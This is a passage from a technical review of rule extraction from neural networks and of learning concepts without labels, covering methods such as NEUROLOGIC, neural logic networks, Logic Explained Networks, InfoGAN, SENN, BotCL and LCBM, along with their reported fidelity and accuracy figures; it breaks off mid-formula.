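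Suppose three concepts have γ values of 3, 2 and 0.5, and the temperature τ is 1. The α values are then 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. Their entropy is 1.11 bits; it would be 1.58 bits if all three concepts mattered equally and 0 if only one did. Dividing each α by the largest gives 1, 0.37 and 0.08. Only concepts at 0.5 or above enter the truth table, so the formula includes only the first concept. If τ were 2, the scaled values would be 1, 0.61 and 0.29, and the formula would include the first two.

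This entropy measures how evenly a class's weight is spread over the concepts, and the classes come from labels. It is unrelated to the entropies in the clustering objective, which measure uncertainty about an example's group. An alternative, an L1 penalty on the γ values, didn't sufficiently reduce the importance of concepts unrelated to the class. The entropy term shrank their importance to zero and left that of the relevant concepts close to 1.

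In the example with a temperature of 1, the truth table omits the second concept, but the network still uses it at 37% strength. Two examples that agree on the first concept could therefore have different outputs, giving the table two identical rows with contradictory results. To deal with imperfect formulas, Barbiero and colleagues rank the clauses by how many examples support each one, then add them one at a time for as long as the formula becomes more accurate on a validation set.

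### Rule extraction in 2025 and 2026

Later work extracts formulas from hidden units of large networks or builds networks that need no translation into formulas. The three methods described here are all supervised, so their rules describe labelled classes.

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, skip the layer-by-layer substitution. They pick one layer of a trained network and look for neurons that separate a class from the rest. For each neuron and class they choose the threshold t with the highest purity, defined as

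(share of the class with activation ≥ t) + (share of all other examples with activation < t)

A perfect detector has a purity of 2. Each of the neurons with the highest purity becomes a predicate that is true when the neuron's activation is at or above its threshold. The patterns of true and false predicates that occur in examples of the class give a formula in disjunctive normal form, which a decision tree learner then compresses.

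On data from a gamma-ray telescope, the method agreed with the network in 90.8% of cases using 6 clauses. ECLAIRE, an earlier method that extracts rules layer by layer, needed 392 clauses for 87.4%, while CGXplain agreed slightly more often, in 91.5% of cases, with about 7 clauses. Geng and colleagues also applied their method to DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules over the first of its six layers classified only 38.92% of tweets correctly. Rules over the last layer reached 80.58%, almost the same as the model's own 80.59%, but these accuracies don't measure how often the rules and the model agree. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 19.4% of tweets could disagree on as many as 38.8%.

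These accurate rules also have no readable names, because their predicates are neurons. To translate them, Geng and colleagues masked words in a tweet and checked whether an active clause switched off. For sadness, the last layer gave words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". Used as a classifier, the translated rules for sadness had an F1 score of only 0.499, though an existing dictionary of emotional words scored lower, at 0.297. The translation therefore seems to lose much of what makes the original rules accurate. The rule networks of 2020 and 2021 don't need this translation because their inputs already have names.

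In Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, the units perform logical operations by design. Each weight lies between −1 and 1. In an "and" unit, a weight of 1 means that the concept must be present, −1 that it must be absent, and 0 that it is irrelevant. With weights of 1 for Even and −1 for Odd, and leaving out the unit's bias, the output is

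Even · (1 − Odd)

so scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.72. Multiplying in this way is exact when the inputs are 0 or 1, but otherwise assumes that they are independent. If a classifier cannot tell a four from a nine and gives both Even and Odd a score of 0.5, the probability of "Even and not Odd" is 0.5, while the unit outputs 0.25.

During training the weights take values between 0 and ±1, such as 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy", which have no clear logical meaning. An algorithm then goes through the weights one at a time, starting with the last layer and the largest weights, and sets each to 0 or ±1, whichever gives the smaller loss. The weights in this example might become 1, −1 and 0, which means "a ball that is not green". One layer of "and" units feeds a layer of "or" units, so the finished network is already a formula in disjunctive normal form.

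Perreault and colleagues tested whether their network finds the true rules on problems where those rules are known. It recovered all eight winning lines, and nothing else, from finished tic-tac-toe boards. On an artificial problem defined by fifteen rules, it recovered just over half of them, with an F1 score of 79.2%. A similar network with a weighted sum at the end scored 95.3% on that problem using about a hundred rules, none of which was among the true fifteen. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the extracted rules are the ones that generated the data. Even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that the rules are the true ones, because one preliminary run on tic-tac-toe replaced the two diagonals of crosses with the rule that crosses win if a diagonal contains no noughts. Perreault and colleagues acknowledge that different runs can give users different rules, that the network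 is hard to train, and that fixing the weights one by one takes a long time.

Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, do without gradual training. Their network has the same two layers, but each weight is either 1, if a term belongs to a clause, or 0. An integer programming solver, a program that searches for the best solution among whole-number choices, minimises

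(number of errors) + α √(n/m) · (number of weights equal to 1)

for n examples and m input features, where α sets the price of each additional term. There is nothing to threshold, prune or substitute afterwards, because the network and the formula are the same object, so a gap like the one for scores of 0.6 and 0.4 cannot arise between them. It can still arise earlier, when continuous measurements have to be divided into true-or-false features.

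Pammer and colleagues' method matched or beat four other interpretable methods on all nine standard data sets, with an average accuracy of 99.0%. Large data sets are the main obstacle. On census data with more than 48,000 people and 130 features, the solver reached only 80.3% accuracy after two hours. Starting from the rules of RIPPER, a fast rule learner from the 1990s, raised this to 85.2% in the same time, and to 85.5% when they also removed 70% of the connections that RIPPER had left unused.

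## Which rules were found and how faithful they are

The two 2020 papers print 34 formulas about digits, objects and faces that were found by maximising mutual information. In the first paper, all the published rules came from a single run of alternating training, from which Ciravegna and colleagues chose what they call the best or most prominent ones. Their networks for photographs of objects had fifty rule units each, and the paper prints four rules from each network. These examples show what kinds of rule the method can find but not how often it finds a sensible one.

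Each formula describes only the photographs in its unit's support, so it doesn't establish a general law about which concepts occur together. For example, the formula "Beak and not Ear" doesn't imply that a photograph with a beak never has ears. A photograph with both would fall outside the support, and the formula would still be true of every photograph inside it. Testing the law would require counting the photographs that have both, and neither paper gives such counts.

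### Digits

The first paper tested two configurations on the digits. Its text describes configuration (a) as having two rule units with six inputs each, and configuration (b) as having ten units with two inputs each. But the rules printed under (a) mention two concepts each, and those under (b) are exactly two rules with six concepts each, so the authors evidently swapped the labels.

The four published rules from the network with ten units are

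- Odd ⊕ Even
- Eight ⊕ Zero
- Nine ∧ ¬Even
- Six ∧ ¬Odd

where ⊕ means that exactly one of the concepts is true. The last two pick out the nines and the sixes, and their second terms add nothing, since a nine is never even and a six is never odd. The first is true of every digit, so it doesn't separate any group from the rest.

The word "exactly" in the first two rules probably comes from the extraction step, which can leave out combinations that never occur in the training data, such as a digit that is both odd and even. It cannot come from the units, because these networks had no hidden layer. If such a unit switches on for Odd alone and for Even alone, and stays off when both are absent, it must also switch on when both are present. The unit may therefore compute a plain "or".

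The network with two units produced longer rules:

Odd ∧ ¬Even ∧ [(One ⊕ Five ⊕ Seven ⊕ Nine) ∨ (¬One ∧ ¬Five ∧ ¬Seven ∧ ¬Nine)]

Even ∧ ¬Odd ∧ ¬One ∧ ¬Five ∧ ¬Nine ∧ (Eight ∨ ¬Eight)

Most of the terms in these rules are redundant. Every odd digit satisfies the square bracket, because 1, 5, 7 and 9 satisfy its first half and 3 satisfies its second. "Eight or not Eight" is always true, and an even digit is never a one, a five or a nine. For real digits the two rules reduce to "Odd and not Even" and "Even and not Odd", so the network had found parity. The rules contain extra terms because each unit had to keep six inputs. Ciravegna and colleagues conclude that rules become harder to read as the fan-in increases.

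### Objects and faces

The rules about photographs fall roughly into exclusions, relations between parts and wholes, and associations. This selection comes from both papers:

| Kind of rule | Objects and their parts | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Beak ∧ ¬Ear ∧ ¬Nose; ¬Foot ∧ Dog; ¬AirplaneBody ∧ Cow; ¬Boat ∧ Handlebar | Bangs ∧ ¬Bald |
| Part and whole | Aeroplane ∧ (Engine ∨ Stern); TvMonitor ∧ (Screen ∨ Table); Beak ∨ Bird | – |
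| Association | Cat ∨ Horse; Bottle ∨ Table | Female ∧ Attractive; BlackHair ∧ Attractive ∧ Young; (Old ∧ GrayHair) ∨ (Old ∧ ¬Young) |

Ciravegna and colleagues compare the first exclusion to human reasoning, since someone who has recognised a beak would immediately rule out ears or a nose. Birds do have ears, but feathers cover the openings, so people who label photographs have nothing to mark. The rule therefore describes only what is visible and labelled, and even then a photograph of a man with a parrot would break the corresponding law. "Dog and not Foot" depends on vocabulary, because the labels have a separate word, Paw, for dogs' feet. The rules about cows and handlebars reflect which things tend to appear in the same photograph. "Bangs and not Bald" follows from the meaning of the words, so it would be true in any collection of faces.

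The part-whole rules come closer to facts about the world, since aeroplanes do have engines and monitors do have screens. However, the monitor rule treats Table the same way as Screen, although a table is not part of a monitor but something monitors often stand on. The network receives only scores for whole images, with no information about where anything is, so it cannot distinguish parts of an object from things that often appear with it, and readers must rely on their own knowledge to do so.

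The associations are the hardest to interpret. "Attractive" records the opinion of whoever labelled the faces, so a rule that contains it partly reflects those opinions. Ciravegna and colleagues write in the second 2020 paper that some rules capture the relationship between Attractive and Young, and between Old and GrayHair. A rule that joins two concepts with "and" is weak evidence that they are related, because unrelated attributes also occur together. If half of all faces were labelled attractive and half were labelled young, and the two labels were unrelated, a quarter of the faces would still have both.

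The rule about grey hair is weaker still. Old is the opposite of Young in these labels, so "Old and not Young" means the same as "Old". That second clause already covers anyone who satisfies "Old and GrayHair", so the whole formula reduces to "Old". Grey hair could matter only where the classifier's scores for Old and Young contradict each other.

The second paper also converts the local rules into global ones, which should hold for every image. It prints four for faces, with six to ten terms each. One contains both "Beard" and "not Beard", so it is true whatever the image shows. Another contains "not Female or not Male", which is always true because Female was defined as the opposite of Male. A global rule about objects is more informative:

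¬Saddle ∨ Bird ∨ Coach ∨ Hand ∨ Nose ∨ Sheep ∨ Stern ∨ Wheel

The rule means that a photograph with a saddle also contains at least one of the other seven things, and such a photograph is likely to contain a wheel or a hand.

When a user chooses the class, the formulas make direct claims about all images, so mistakes are easier to spot. "Aeroplane → Engine ∨ Stern" looks much like the rule in the table, but here Aeroplane was the chosen class and the training did not use mutual information. Another rule of this type is

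Horse ↔ (Hoof ∧ Ear) ∨ (Hoof ∧ Neck)

Cows have hooves, ears and necks too, so this can work only if Hoof is mostly labelled or predicted for horses. The rule for chairs, "Chair → (Table ∧ Sofa) ∨ (Table ∧ ¬Door)", implies that every photograph of a chair also shows a table, which may be common in the collection but is false of chairs in general.

### Recovering parity without rule labels

In their 2021 paper on Logic Explained Networks, Ciravegna and colleagues measured how well unsupervised rules match a known grouping. For this interpretable clustering test, they gave a network with two output units the twelve digit scores and trained it to maximise mutual information, without any information that Even and Odd exclude each other. They tried all three designs: the ψ network, which prunes every unit; the μ network, which prunes only the input concepts; and the ReLU network, which prunes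 separately for each example.

They used these measures of the extracted formulas:

- Explanation accuracy is how well the formula identifies the intended class on unseen examples.
- Fidelity, as before, is the agreement between the formula and the network.
- Complexity is the number of terms once the formula is in disjunctive normal form.
- Consistency is how often the same concepts reappear in the formulas from different runs.

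In the clustering test, the intended classes were the odd and even digits.

| Network | Accuracy of the groups (%) | Explanation accuracy (%) | Complexity | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | 99.90 ± 0.01 | 99.90 ± 0.01 | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 100 |
| μ | 94.91 ± 4.99 | 95.41 ± 4.50 | 2.30 ± 0.64 | 35 |
| ReLU | 96.87 ± 3.04 | 95.97 ± 3.94 | 2.15 ± 0.39 | 45 |

All three designs largely recovered parity, but only the ψ network consistently explained both groups by Even and Odd alone. The other two also used these concepts but sometimes added others, which differed from run to run, and their groups were less reliable. For comparison, a grouping that swapped one even digit with one odd digit would still agree with parity on about 80% of the images.

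The paper doesn't report fidelity for this test. It must have been high for the ψ network, because if the groups and the formulas are each wrong on 0.1% of images, they can disagree on at most 0.2%. By the same reasoning, the groups and formulas for the μ network could disagree on up to nearly 10%.

The result shows that the objective and the pruning can work together as intended. Of the 126 equally good ways to split the digits in half, the ψ network found the one with a simple description every time. But the test was easy because Even and Odd were among the inputs, the researchers asked for two groups, and the right answer was known beforehand. Calculating each of the twelve concepts' entropy separately would also have pointed to parity, because Even and Odd have the highest entropy.

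Ciravegna and colleagues did not compare their method with any others, saying that competing methods work only with labels. One could build a comparison without labels by grouping the concept scores with k-means and training a decision tree to predict the groups. Unsupervised methods for explaining clusters also existed by then. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019) rewrites a trained k-means model, without retraining it, as a neural network that computes the same function, and uses that network to explain why each example belongs to its cluster. Without such comparisons, we cannot tell whether mutual information finds better rules than simpler methods.

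### Accurate networks with wrong formulas

The supervised tests in the same paper show how much a formula can differ from the network it describes. In the parity test, the networks predicted Even and Odd from the ten digit scores. In the test on MIMIC-II, a collection of intensive care records, they used 90 features to predict whether a patient would be alive 28 days after admission. In the bird test, they classified birds into 200 species from 108 attributes. All figures except complexity are percentages.

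| Task and network | Network accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Fidelity | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit parity, ψ | 99.80 | 65.64 | 65.68 | 96.9 | 96.00 |
| Digit parity, μ | 99.83 | 99.74 | 99.83 | 80.5 | 100.00 |
| Digit parity, ReLU | 99.88 | 99.74 | 99.85 | 73.3 | 100.00 |
| MIMIC-II, ψ | 77.19 | 49.51 | 51.63 | 20.6 | 27.62 |
| MIMIC-II, μ | 80.00 | 71.84 | 88.37 | 15.8 | 71.43 |
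| MIMIC-II, ReLU | 80.11 | 70.28 | 75.62 | 39.5 | 53.75 |
| Birds, ψ | 91.92 | 76.10 | 77.34 | 16.0 | 41.43 |
| Birds, μ | 92.21 | 93.69 | 95.21 | 14.7 | 76.92 |
| Birds, ReLU | 92.29 | 87.96 | 89.28 | 60.6 | 44.17 |

On digit parity, the ψ network was almost always right, but its formula gave a different answer for about one image in three because rounding the hidden units caused errors in the conversion to logic. This problem does not show in the consistency score, which was 96% because the formulas used nearly the same concepts in every run, even though they combined them wrongly.

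The same design had described parity perfectly well in the clustering test. There, Even and Odd were inputs, so a unit with very few connections was enough. In the supervised test the inputs were the ten digits, and a correct formula needs about half of them. The best published formula from the μ network is

Even ↔ ¬One ∧ ¬Three ∧ ¬Five ∧ ¬Seven ∧ ¬Nine

which is correct for every digit. It is also far shorter than that network's average formula, which had 80.5 terms.

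For the other tasks, fidelity is a better guide to how faithful a formula is than the gap between the accuracy columns, which seem to measure different things. A decision tree has a fidelity of 100% by definition, because its formula makes the predictions, so its two accuracies would be equal if they were measured the same way. On digits they almost are, at 99.75% and 99.74%. On MIMIC-II, however, the tree scored 77.53% and its formula 69.15%, while on birds the tree scored 81.62% and its formula 89.36%. In tests on the same data sets, Ciravegna describes explanation accuracy as an average of F1 scores over the classes, which would account for such differences. The μ network's gap of 8 points on MIMIC-II is about the same as the tree's, so it isn't evidence of a bad formula.

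By that measure the ψ network did badly on every supervised task, with values from 51.63% to 77.34%. On MIMIC-II, one of its best formulas was

Death ↔ stroke ∨ bun_first_NORMAL ∨ sapsi_first_HIGH

where the second term means that the first measurement of urea nitrogen in the blood was normal and the third that a score for the severity of illness was high. Taken literally, every patient with a normal urea result dies. The μ network's example, "Death ↔ stroke ∧ age_HIGH ∧ ¬atrial_fibrillation", is easier to believe as a list of risk factors, apart from its last term, but it still claims that nobody else dies. With a fidelity of 88.37%, such formulas misdescribe the network for roughly one patient in nine.

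A faithful formula can also change from run to run. In the comparison Ciravegna reports, the entropy-based network of Barbiero and colleagues, which selects concepts during training, reached a fidelity of 99.86% on birds, against 77.34% for the ψ network, but had a consistency of only 35.52%. Different runs can therefore base equally faithful formulas on different attributes of the same bird, so a single run doesn't show which attributes matter.

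These figures are relevant to the 2020 rules because those rules came from networks with the ψ design. The digit networks had no hidden layer, so only their inputs and outputs were rounded, and their short rules may well be faithful. Some of the rules about objects and faces, including those about aeroplane engines and grey hair, came from networks with a hidden layer, where rounding errors can build up. Neither 2020 paper reports fidelity for any rule.

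### Later uses

The group's later work concentrated on supervised rules. The 2021 paper cites the two 2020 papers as the other applications of interpretable clustering, all of which use the ψ network. Ciravegna's thesis, published in 2025, reprints the rules for objects and faces from the second 2020 paper. He names the learning capacity lost through pruning as the main drawback, and writes that this is why the ψ networks in that work only explained another network and never served as classifiers. He also warns that extracted rules may contain biases from the data set, and that people without training may find logical formulas hard to interpret. His proposed future work includes a user study comparing types of explanation.

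In 2021 Ciravegna and colleagues used rules about bird species, learned with labels, to detect adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. The alteration may change the predicted species without changing the predicted attributes to match, so the predictions break a rule and the system can reject the image. This significantly raised the classifier's accuracy under attack. The longer rules from the ReLU network gave better protection than the more readable rules from the μ network, but took more computation.

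*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) applies rule extraction to graph neural networks, whose inputs are sets of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The method starts with a trained network and explanations of its individual predictions, which pick out parts of the input graphs. It groups similar parts into clusters and treats each cluster as a concept. It then combines the concepts into formulas for the network's classes, using the truth-table procedure of Barbiero and colleagues without their entropy penalty. The concepts come from clustering and have no names or labels, while the formulas describe classes that the network already predicts, which is the reverse of the 2020 setup.

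## Learning the concepts themselves from images without concept labels

A rule network can only relate the concepts it receives as inputs. In the work of 2020 and 2021, people chose and labelled those concepts. Labelling takes time, and a property that nobody thought of cannot appear in any rule. Several methods therefore learn the concepts from the images. Two early ones did this by maximising mutual information. Most later ones use other training objectives, and many still need class labels, such as the species of each bird, but not concept labels.

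### InfoGAN

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan et al., 2016) builds on the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two competing networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D is trained to tell generated images from real ones. In an ordinary GAN, changing a single number in z may change a digit's slant, thickness and shape all at once. InfoGAN gives the generator a second input, a short code c, meant to capture the main properties of the image. For the digits, c had one part with ten equally likely values and two parts that could each take any value from −1 to 1.

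A generator can ignore the code and still produce convincing images. To prevent this, the objective rewards mutual information between the code and the image x = G(z, c):

min_G max_D V(D, G) − λ I(c; x)

Here V is the ordinary GAN objective and λ sets the weight of the new term. The mutual information is H(c) − H(c|x). H(c) is known, because Chen and colleagues chose the distribution of the code themselves. H(c|x) depends on P(c|x), the true probability of each code given the image, which is hard to compute. A further network, Q, therefore guesses the code from the image. For any image,

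E[log P(c|x)] = E[log Q(c|x)] + D_KL(P(·|x) ‖ Q(·|x))

where the averages are over codes drawn from P(c|x). The divergence is never negative, so replacing P with Q can only lower the value. Averaging over images and adding H(c) gives a lower bound:

I(c; x) ≥ H(c) + E[log Q(c|x)]

One can estimate the right-hand side by drawing a code, generating an image from it and checking the probability Q gives that code. With ten equally likely values, H(c) is 3.32 bits. If Q always gives the right value a probability of 0.9, the bound is 3.32 − 0.15 = 3.17 bits, and if Q always gives it 0.1, the bound is 0. Training adjusts both Q and the generator, so the generator learns to make images from which Q can identify the code. Because the code values are equally likely by design, training only has to reduce the conditional entropy.

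On the digits, the bound quickly reached its maximum of 3.32 bits, which is small enough that the limits on certifying mutual information don't affect it. Changing the ten-valued part of the code mostly changed the digit. When Chen and colleagues matched each value to a digit and used Q as a classifier, it was wrong on 5% of images. Of the other two parts, one controlled the digit's slant and the other its width. On photographs of celebrities, parts of the code corresponded to glasses, hairstyle, emotion and the direction of the face.

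InfoGAN used no labels in training, but the researchers' expectations influenced the results. For computer-generated faces and chairs, they published whichever of five runs looked most like earlier supervised results. They also used different settings for different properties, such as a weight on the continuous part of the code of 10 in the run that found the rotation of chairs and 0.05 in the run that found their width. One would expect this from Locatello and colleagues' proof that unlabelled images alone cannot determine the underlying factors.

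### Filters that respond to one part of an object

In a convolutional network, each filter produces an n × n map of how strongly it responds at each location in the image. In an ordinary network, one filter may respond to both the head and the legs of a cat. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) adds a loss to each filter in the top layers to push it towards responding to a single part. The loss is minus the mutual information between the filter's maps and a set of n² + 1 templates.

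Each of the first n² templates describes the ideal map for a part at one location. Its values are highest there and fall with distance until they become negative. The last template is negative everywhere and describes an image without the part. The better a map matches a template, the higher the probability of the map given that template. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) explains that high mutual information means the part's location roughly determines the map.

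Zhang and colleagues show that the loss consists of a constant and two conditional entropies. One is the uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's category, and the other is the uncertainty about where the part is. A filter that responds equally to both eyes of a cat would fit two location templates equally well, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty about the location. The loss therefore favours a filter that responds to only one eye.

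This training requires category labels, though no one has to label parts such as heads or legs. The network learns to classify labelled images, and the filter loss uses the same labels. The loss assigns each filter to the category whose images activate it most, and for images of any other category the target is the template for an absent part. Most of the layers also came from a network already trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images.

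Zhang and colleagues tested the filters on images with labelled parts, measuring how often a filter's active region overlapped sufficiently with the part it matched best. For six kinds of animal, the average rose from 0.495 to 0.770 in VGG-16 and from 0.348 to 0.654 in AlexNet, both standard networks. VGG-16's accuracy on the same animals fell from 98.7% to 95.4% when it had to recognise one kind at a time, but rose slightly when it had to recognise all six. Most of the filters responded to heads. The loss treats each filter separately, so it does not prevent many filters from learning the same part.

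### Classifiers that learn their own concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer with one unit for each concept, through which all information must pass on its way to the classification. In the original version people label the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, learned them instead. Their design, SENN, calculates the score for a class as

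f(x) = Σ_i θ_i(x) h_i(x)

where h_i(x) is the strength of concept i in the image and θ_i(x) is its weight, which a second network calculates for each image. A penalty keeps the weights nearly constant for similar images, so that they can serve as an explanation. The concepts come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The full loss adds up the classification error, the penalty on changing weights and the reconstruction error. It needs class labels and contains no mutual information.

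SENN's concepts have no names, so users see the training images that activate each one most strongly. On handwritten digits, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in sevens. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) compared the five concepts of another such network with human-defined stroke features. Three of them correlated with vertical lines (0.71), horizontal lines (0.71) and loops (0.57), while the other two matched none of the features well. *Q-SENN* (2023), a successor to SENN, calls this kind of manual matching laborious.

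*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) added information about location. Its model, BotCL, learns a prototype for each concept and uses attention to find the regions of an image that match it. The total attention gives a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of the concept, and a single weighted sum of these scores gives the class. On the digits, zeros and nines shared three concepts and differed in a fourth, the lower end of the nine's vertical stroke. When the researchers set this concept's score to 0 and reconstructed a nine from the remaining scores, the result looked like a zero.

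Reconstruction worked well for the digits, where strokes have regular positions, but a few scores are not enough to rebuild a natural photograph. For photographs, BotCL uses a contrastive loss, which makes the scores of two images similar if they belong to the same class and different otherwise. This loss uses the class labels, although Wang and colleagues call it self-supervision. With it, BotCL recognised 74.0% of birds, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary network and 64.2% for SENN. Wang and colleagues use mutual information only in their user study, to measure how much people's descriptions of different concepts overlap.

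The number of concepts has to suit the data, because accuracy drops with too few and training tends to fail with too many. *DDxBasis* (2026) builds on BotCL to classify medical images. It looks for concepts at every layer of a fixed network and adds a description of texture, because an average over a region loses details such as the symmetry of a lesion's border.

### The Learnable Concept-Based Model

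SENN and BotCL pass on a single number for each concept, which limits how much a short list of concepts can convey. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) gives each concept an on-off variable and an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that describes how the concept appears in a particular image. The embedding for "vehicle", for example, could capture the vehicle's colour and size. Ciravegna and Barbiero, who had worked on rules over labelled concepts, co-wrote the paper.

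The Learnable Concept-Based Model processes an image as follows:

1. A pretrained network, which stays fixed, turns the image into features.
2. A small network for each concept j turns the features into an embedding **c**_j.
3. The model compares the embedding with a learned prototype **t**_j to get the probability that the concept is present, π_j = σ(**c**_j · **t**_j).
4. It draws the on-off variable ĉ_j, which is 1 with probability π_j and 0 otherwise.
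5. The score for class i is Σ_j w_ij ĉ_j, where a further network calculates each weight w_ij from the embedding **c**_j.
6. A decoder reconstructs the image from the embeddings of the concepts that are on.

Ideally, training would maximise log p(x, y), the log-probability of the image and its class label, but this requires a sum over all possible concept values. De Santis and colleagues maximise a lower bound instead:

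E_q[log p(x|c)] + E_q[log p(y|c)] − D_KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c))

The distribution q(c|x) gives the model's concept probabilities for an image, and p(c) is a prior, the distribution expected in advance. The objective's terms reward accurate reconstruction and correct classification, and penalise departures from the prior. Writing reconstruction and classification as separate terms assumes that the image and its class are independent once the concepts are known. The objective doesn't include mutual information, which the researchers measure only afterwards.

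### Why the prior applies to batch averages

The prior sets how often a concept should be active, for example with probability α = 0.2. The standard bound applies this prior to each image separately, which would push the model towards assigning every concept a probability of 0.2 in every image. De Santis and colleagues therefore average the predicted probability π_j over a batch and compare only that average with α.

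Suppose a concept is present in 20% of images and the model always detects it with certainty. Applied to each image, the penalty is log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits where the concept is present and log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits where it is absent, or 0.72 bits on average. Applied to the batch average of 0.2, it is 0. The difference of 0.72 bits is exactly the mutual information between the image and the on-off variable. In general, if q̄ is the average of q(c|x) over the images,

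average of D_KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c)) = I(X;C) + D_KL(q̄(c) ‖ p(c))

The standard penalty therefore discourages concepts from carrying information about the image, and averaging first removes this part of the penalty. The remainder resembles the balancing term of the clustering objective, which Gomes and colleagues wrote as a divergence from an even split. Here the target is α, and each concept has its own variable, so several can be on at once. Setting α to 0.2 also helps rare concepts, since a concept found in 1% of images has a penalty of 0.26 bits, slightly less than the 0.32 bits for one found in half of them.

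The averaged penalty does not reward certainty, because a model that outputs 0.2 for every image also has a penalty of 0. Certainty has to come from the other two terms, since switching a concept on and off at random worsens both reconstruction and classification.

### Accuracy and reconstruction

De Santis and colleagues compared their model (LCBM) with SENN, BotCL, ProtoPNet and LF-CBM. BotCL used its contrastive loss. ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with learned examples. LF-CBM takes concept names from a language model, or known names where they exist, and scores them with an image-text model such as CLIP. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and the last column gives those of an ordinary network trained end to end.

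| Data set | Concepts | SENN | BotCL | ProtoPNet | LF-CBM | LCBM | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, even or odd | 10 | 96.1 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 98.6 |
| Sum of two digits | 10 | 59.6 | 44.8 | 70.5 | 56.7 | 75.4 | 73.5 |
| CIFAR10 | 15 | 75.6 | 77.1 | 75.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR100 | 20 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 59.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 30 | 38.2 | 33.6 | 39.6 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
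| Skin lesions | 14 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 46.0 | 81.8 | 82.2 |
| Birds, 200 species | 112 | 44.8 | 51.1 | 55.8 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 68.0 |

LCBM's advantage was largest where there were far fewer concepts than classes, as on Tiny ImageNet. The paper reports that LCBM loses no more than 1–2% accuracy compared with the ordinary network, but on birds it lost 7.4 points. The gap shrank to 0.6 points when all the models used a more powerful pretrained network. The comparison may also understate BotCL's accuracy, which was 74.0% on birds in its own paper, with 50 concepts and a different set-up. Here BotCL had 112 concepts, and Wang and colleagues had warned that training tends to fail with many concepts.

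Reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between the original and reconstructed images, was lowest for LCBM on every data set except birds, where it tied with SENN:

| Model | Even or odd | Sum of digits | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Tiny ImageNet | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotCL | 1.40 | 1.57 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.35 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| SENN | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
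| LCBM | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

LCBM's decoder receives 128 numbers for each concept that is on, while the decoders in the other two models receive one number per concept. LCBM's error should therefore be lower even if its concepts are no better.

### Concepts proposed by a language model

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, start with words. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, writes 16 descriptions of each unlabelled image. CLIP, which stays fixed, then scores how well each description c picks out its own image x from a batch:

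R(c, x) = log( exp(t_c · v_x / τ) / Σ_x′ exp(t_c · v_x′ / τ) )

Here t_c and v_x are CLIP's representations of the description and the image, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all images in the batch. If "small bird" fits a hundred images equally well and none of the others, it scores log₂(1/100), or −6.6 bits. A description of the wing bars that fits only three images scores −1.6 bits. In each of ten rounds, the method pairs high-scoring descriptions with low-scoring ones and trains the language model to prefer the higher-scoring one.

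The score has the same form as the negative InfoNCE loss, so its average plus log N is a lower bound on the mutual information between images and descriptions. Xiang and colleagues do not mention mutual information, and they train on preferences between descriptions rather than on the average score.

Training used 1,300 photographs of plants and animals. To test the concepts, Xiang and colleagues listed them, described each image by its CLIP similarity to every concept, and trained a simple classifier with class labels. On eight data sets, including galaxies, skin lesions and CT scans, the trained model's concepts gave accuracies 8 to 23 points higher than concepts from the same language model before training. Their accuracy was also 0.5 to 13 points higher than that of the best of four other concept-based methods on every data set.

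Altering the images before scoring them helped in Invariant Information Clustering, but here it slightly reduced accuracy, from 83.5% to between 80.8% and 82.7%. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 260 images. If so, the largest drop is seven images.

In another test, the trained model described photographs of skin lesions. Many photographs of benign lesions contain coloured calibration patches, which a classifier can mistake for a sign that a lesion is benign. Its concepts included "orange circular marker", although nobody had given the model information about the patches. The researchers used labels for the patches to choose which groups of concepts to filter on. After they removed the photographs that matched those groups and retrained the classifier, adding a patch to a malignant lesion misled it in 59.9% of cases, down from 74.9%.

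These concepts have names from the start because the language model and CLIP had already learned from text about images. The method therefore needs no new labels, but it still depends on human descriptions. It may also miss properties that CLIP cannot recognise or the language model cannot describe.

### Concepts for robot manipulation

*HiMaCon* (2025) learns concepts from recordings of robots at work, which contain the images from two cameras and the position of the gripper. At each moment an encoder produces a list of 256 numbers, Z, that is meant to represent the current step of the task, such as opening a drawer. The stated goal is to maximise the conditional mutual information between any group of sensors S and the remaining sensors R:

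I(O_S; O_R | Z) = H(O_S | Z) − H(O_S | O_R, Z)

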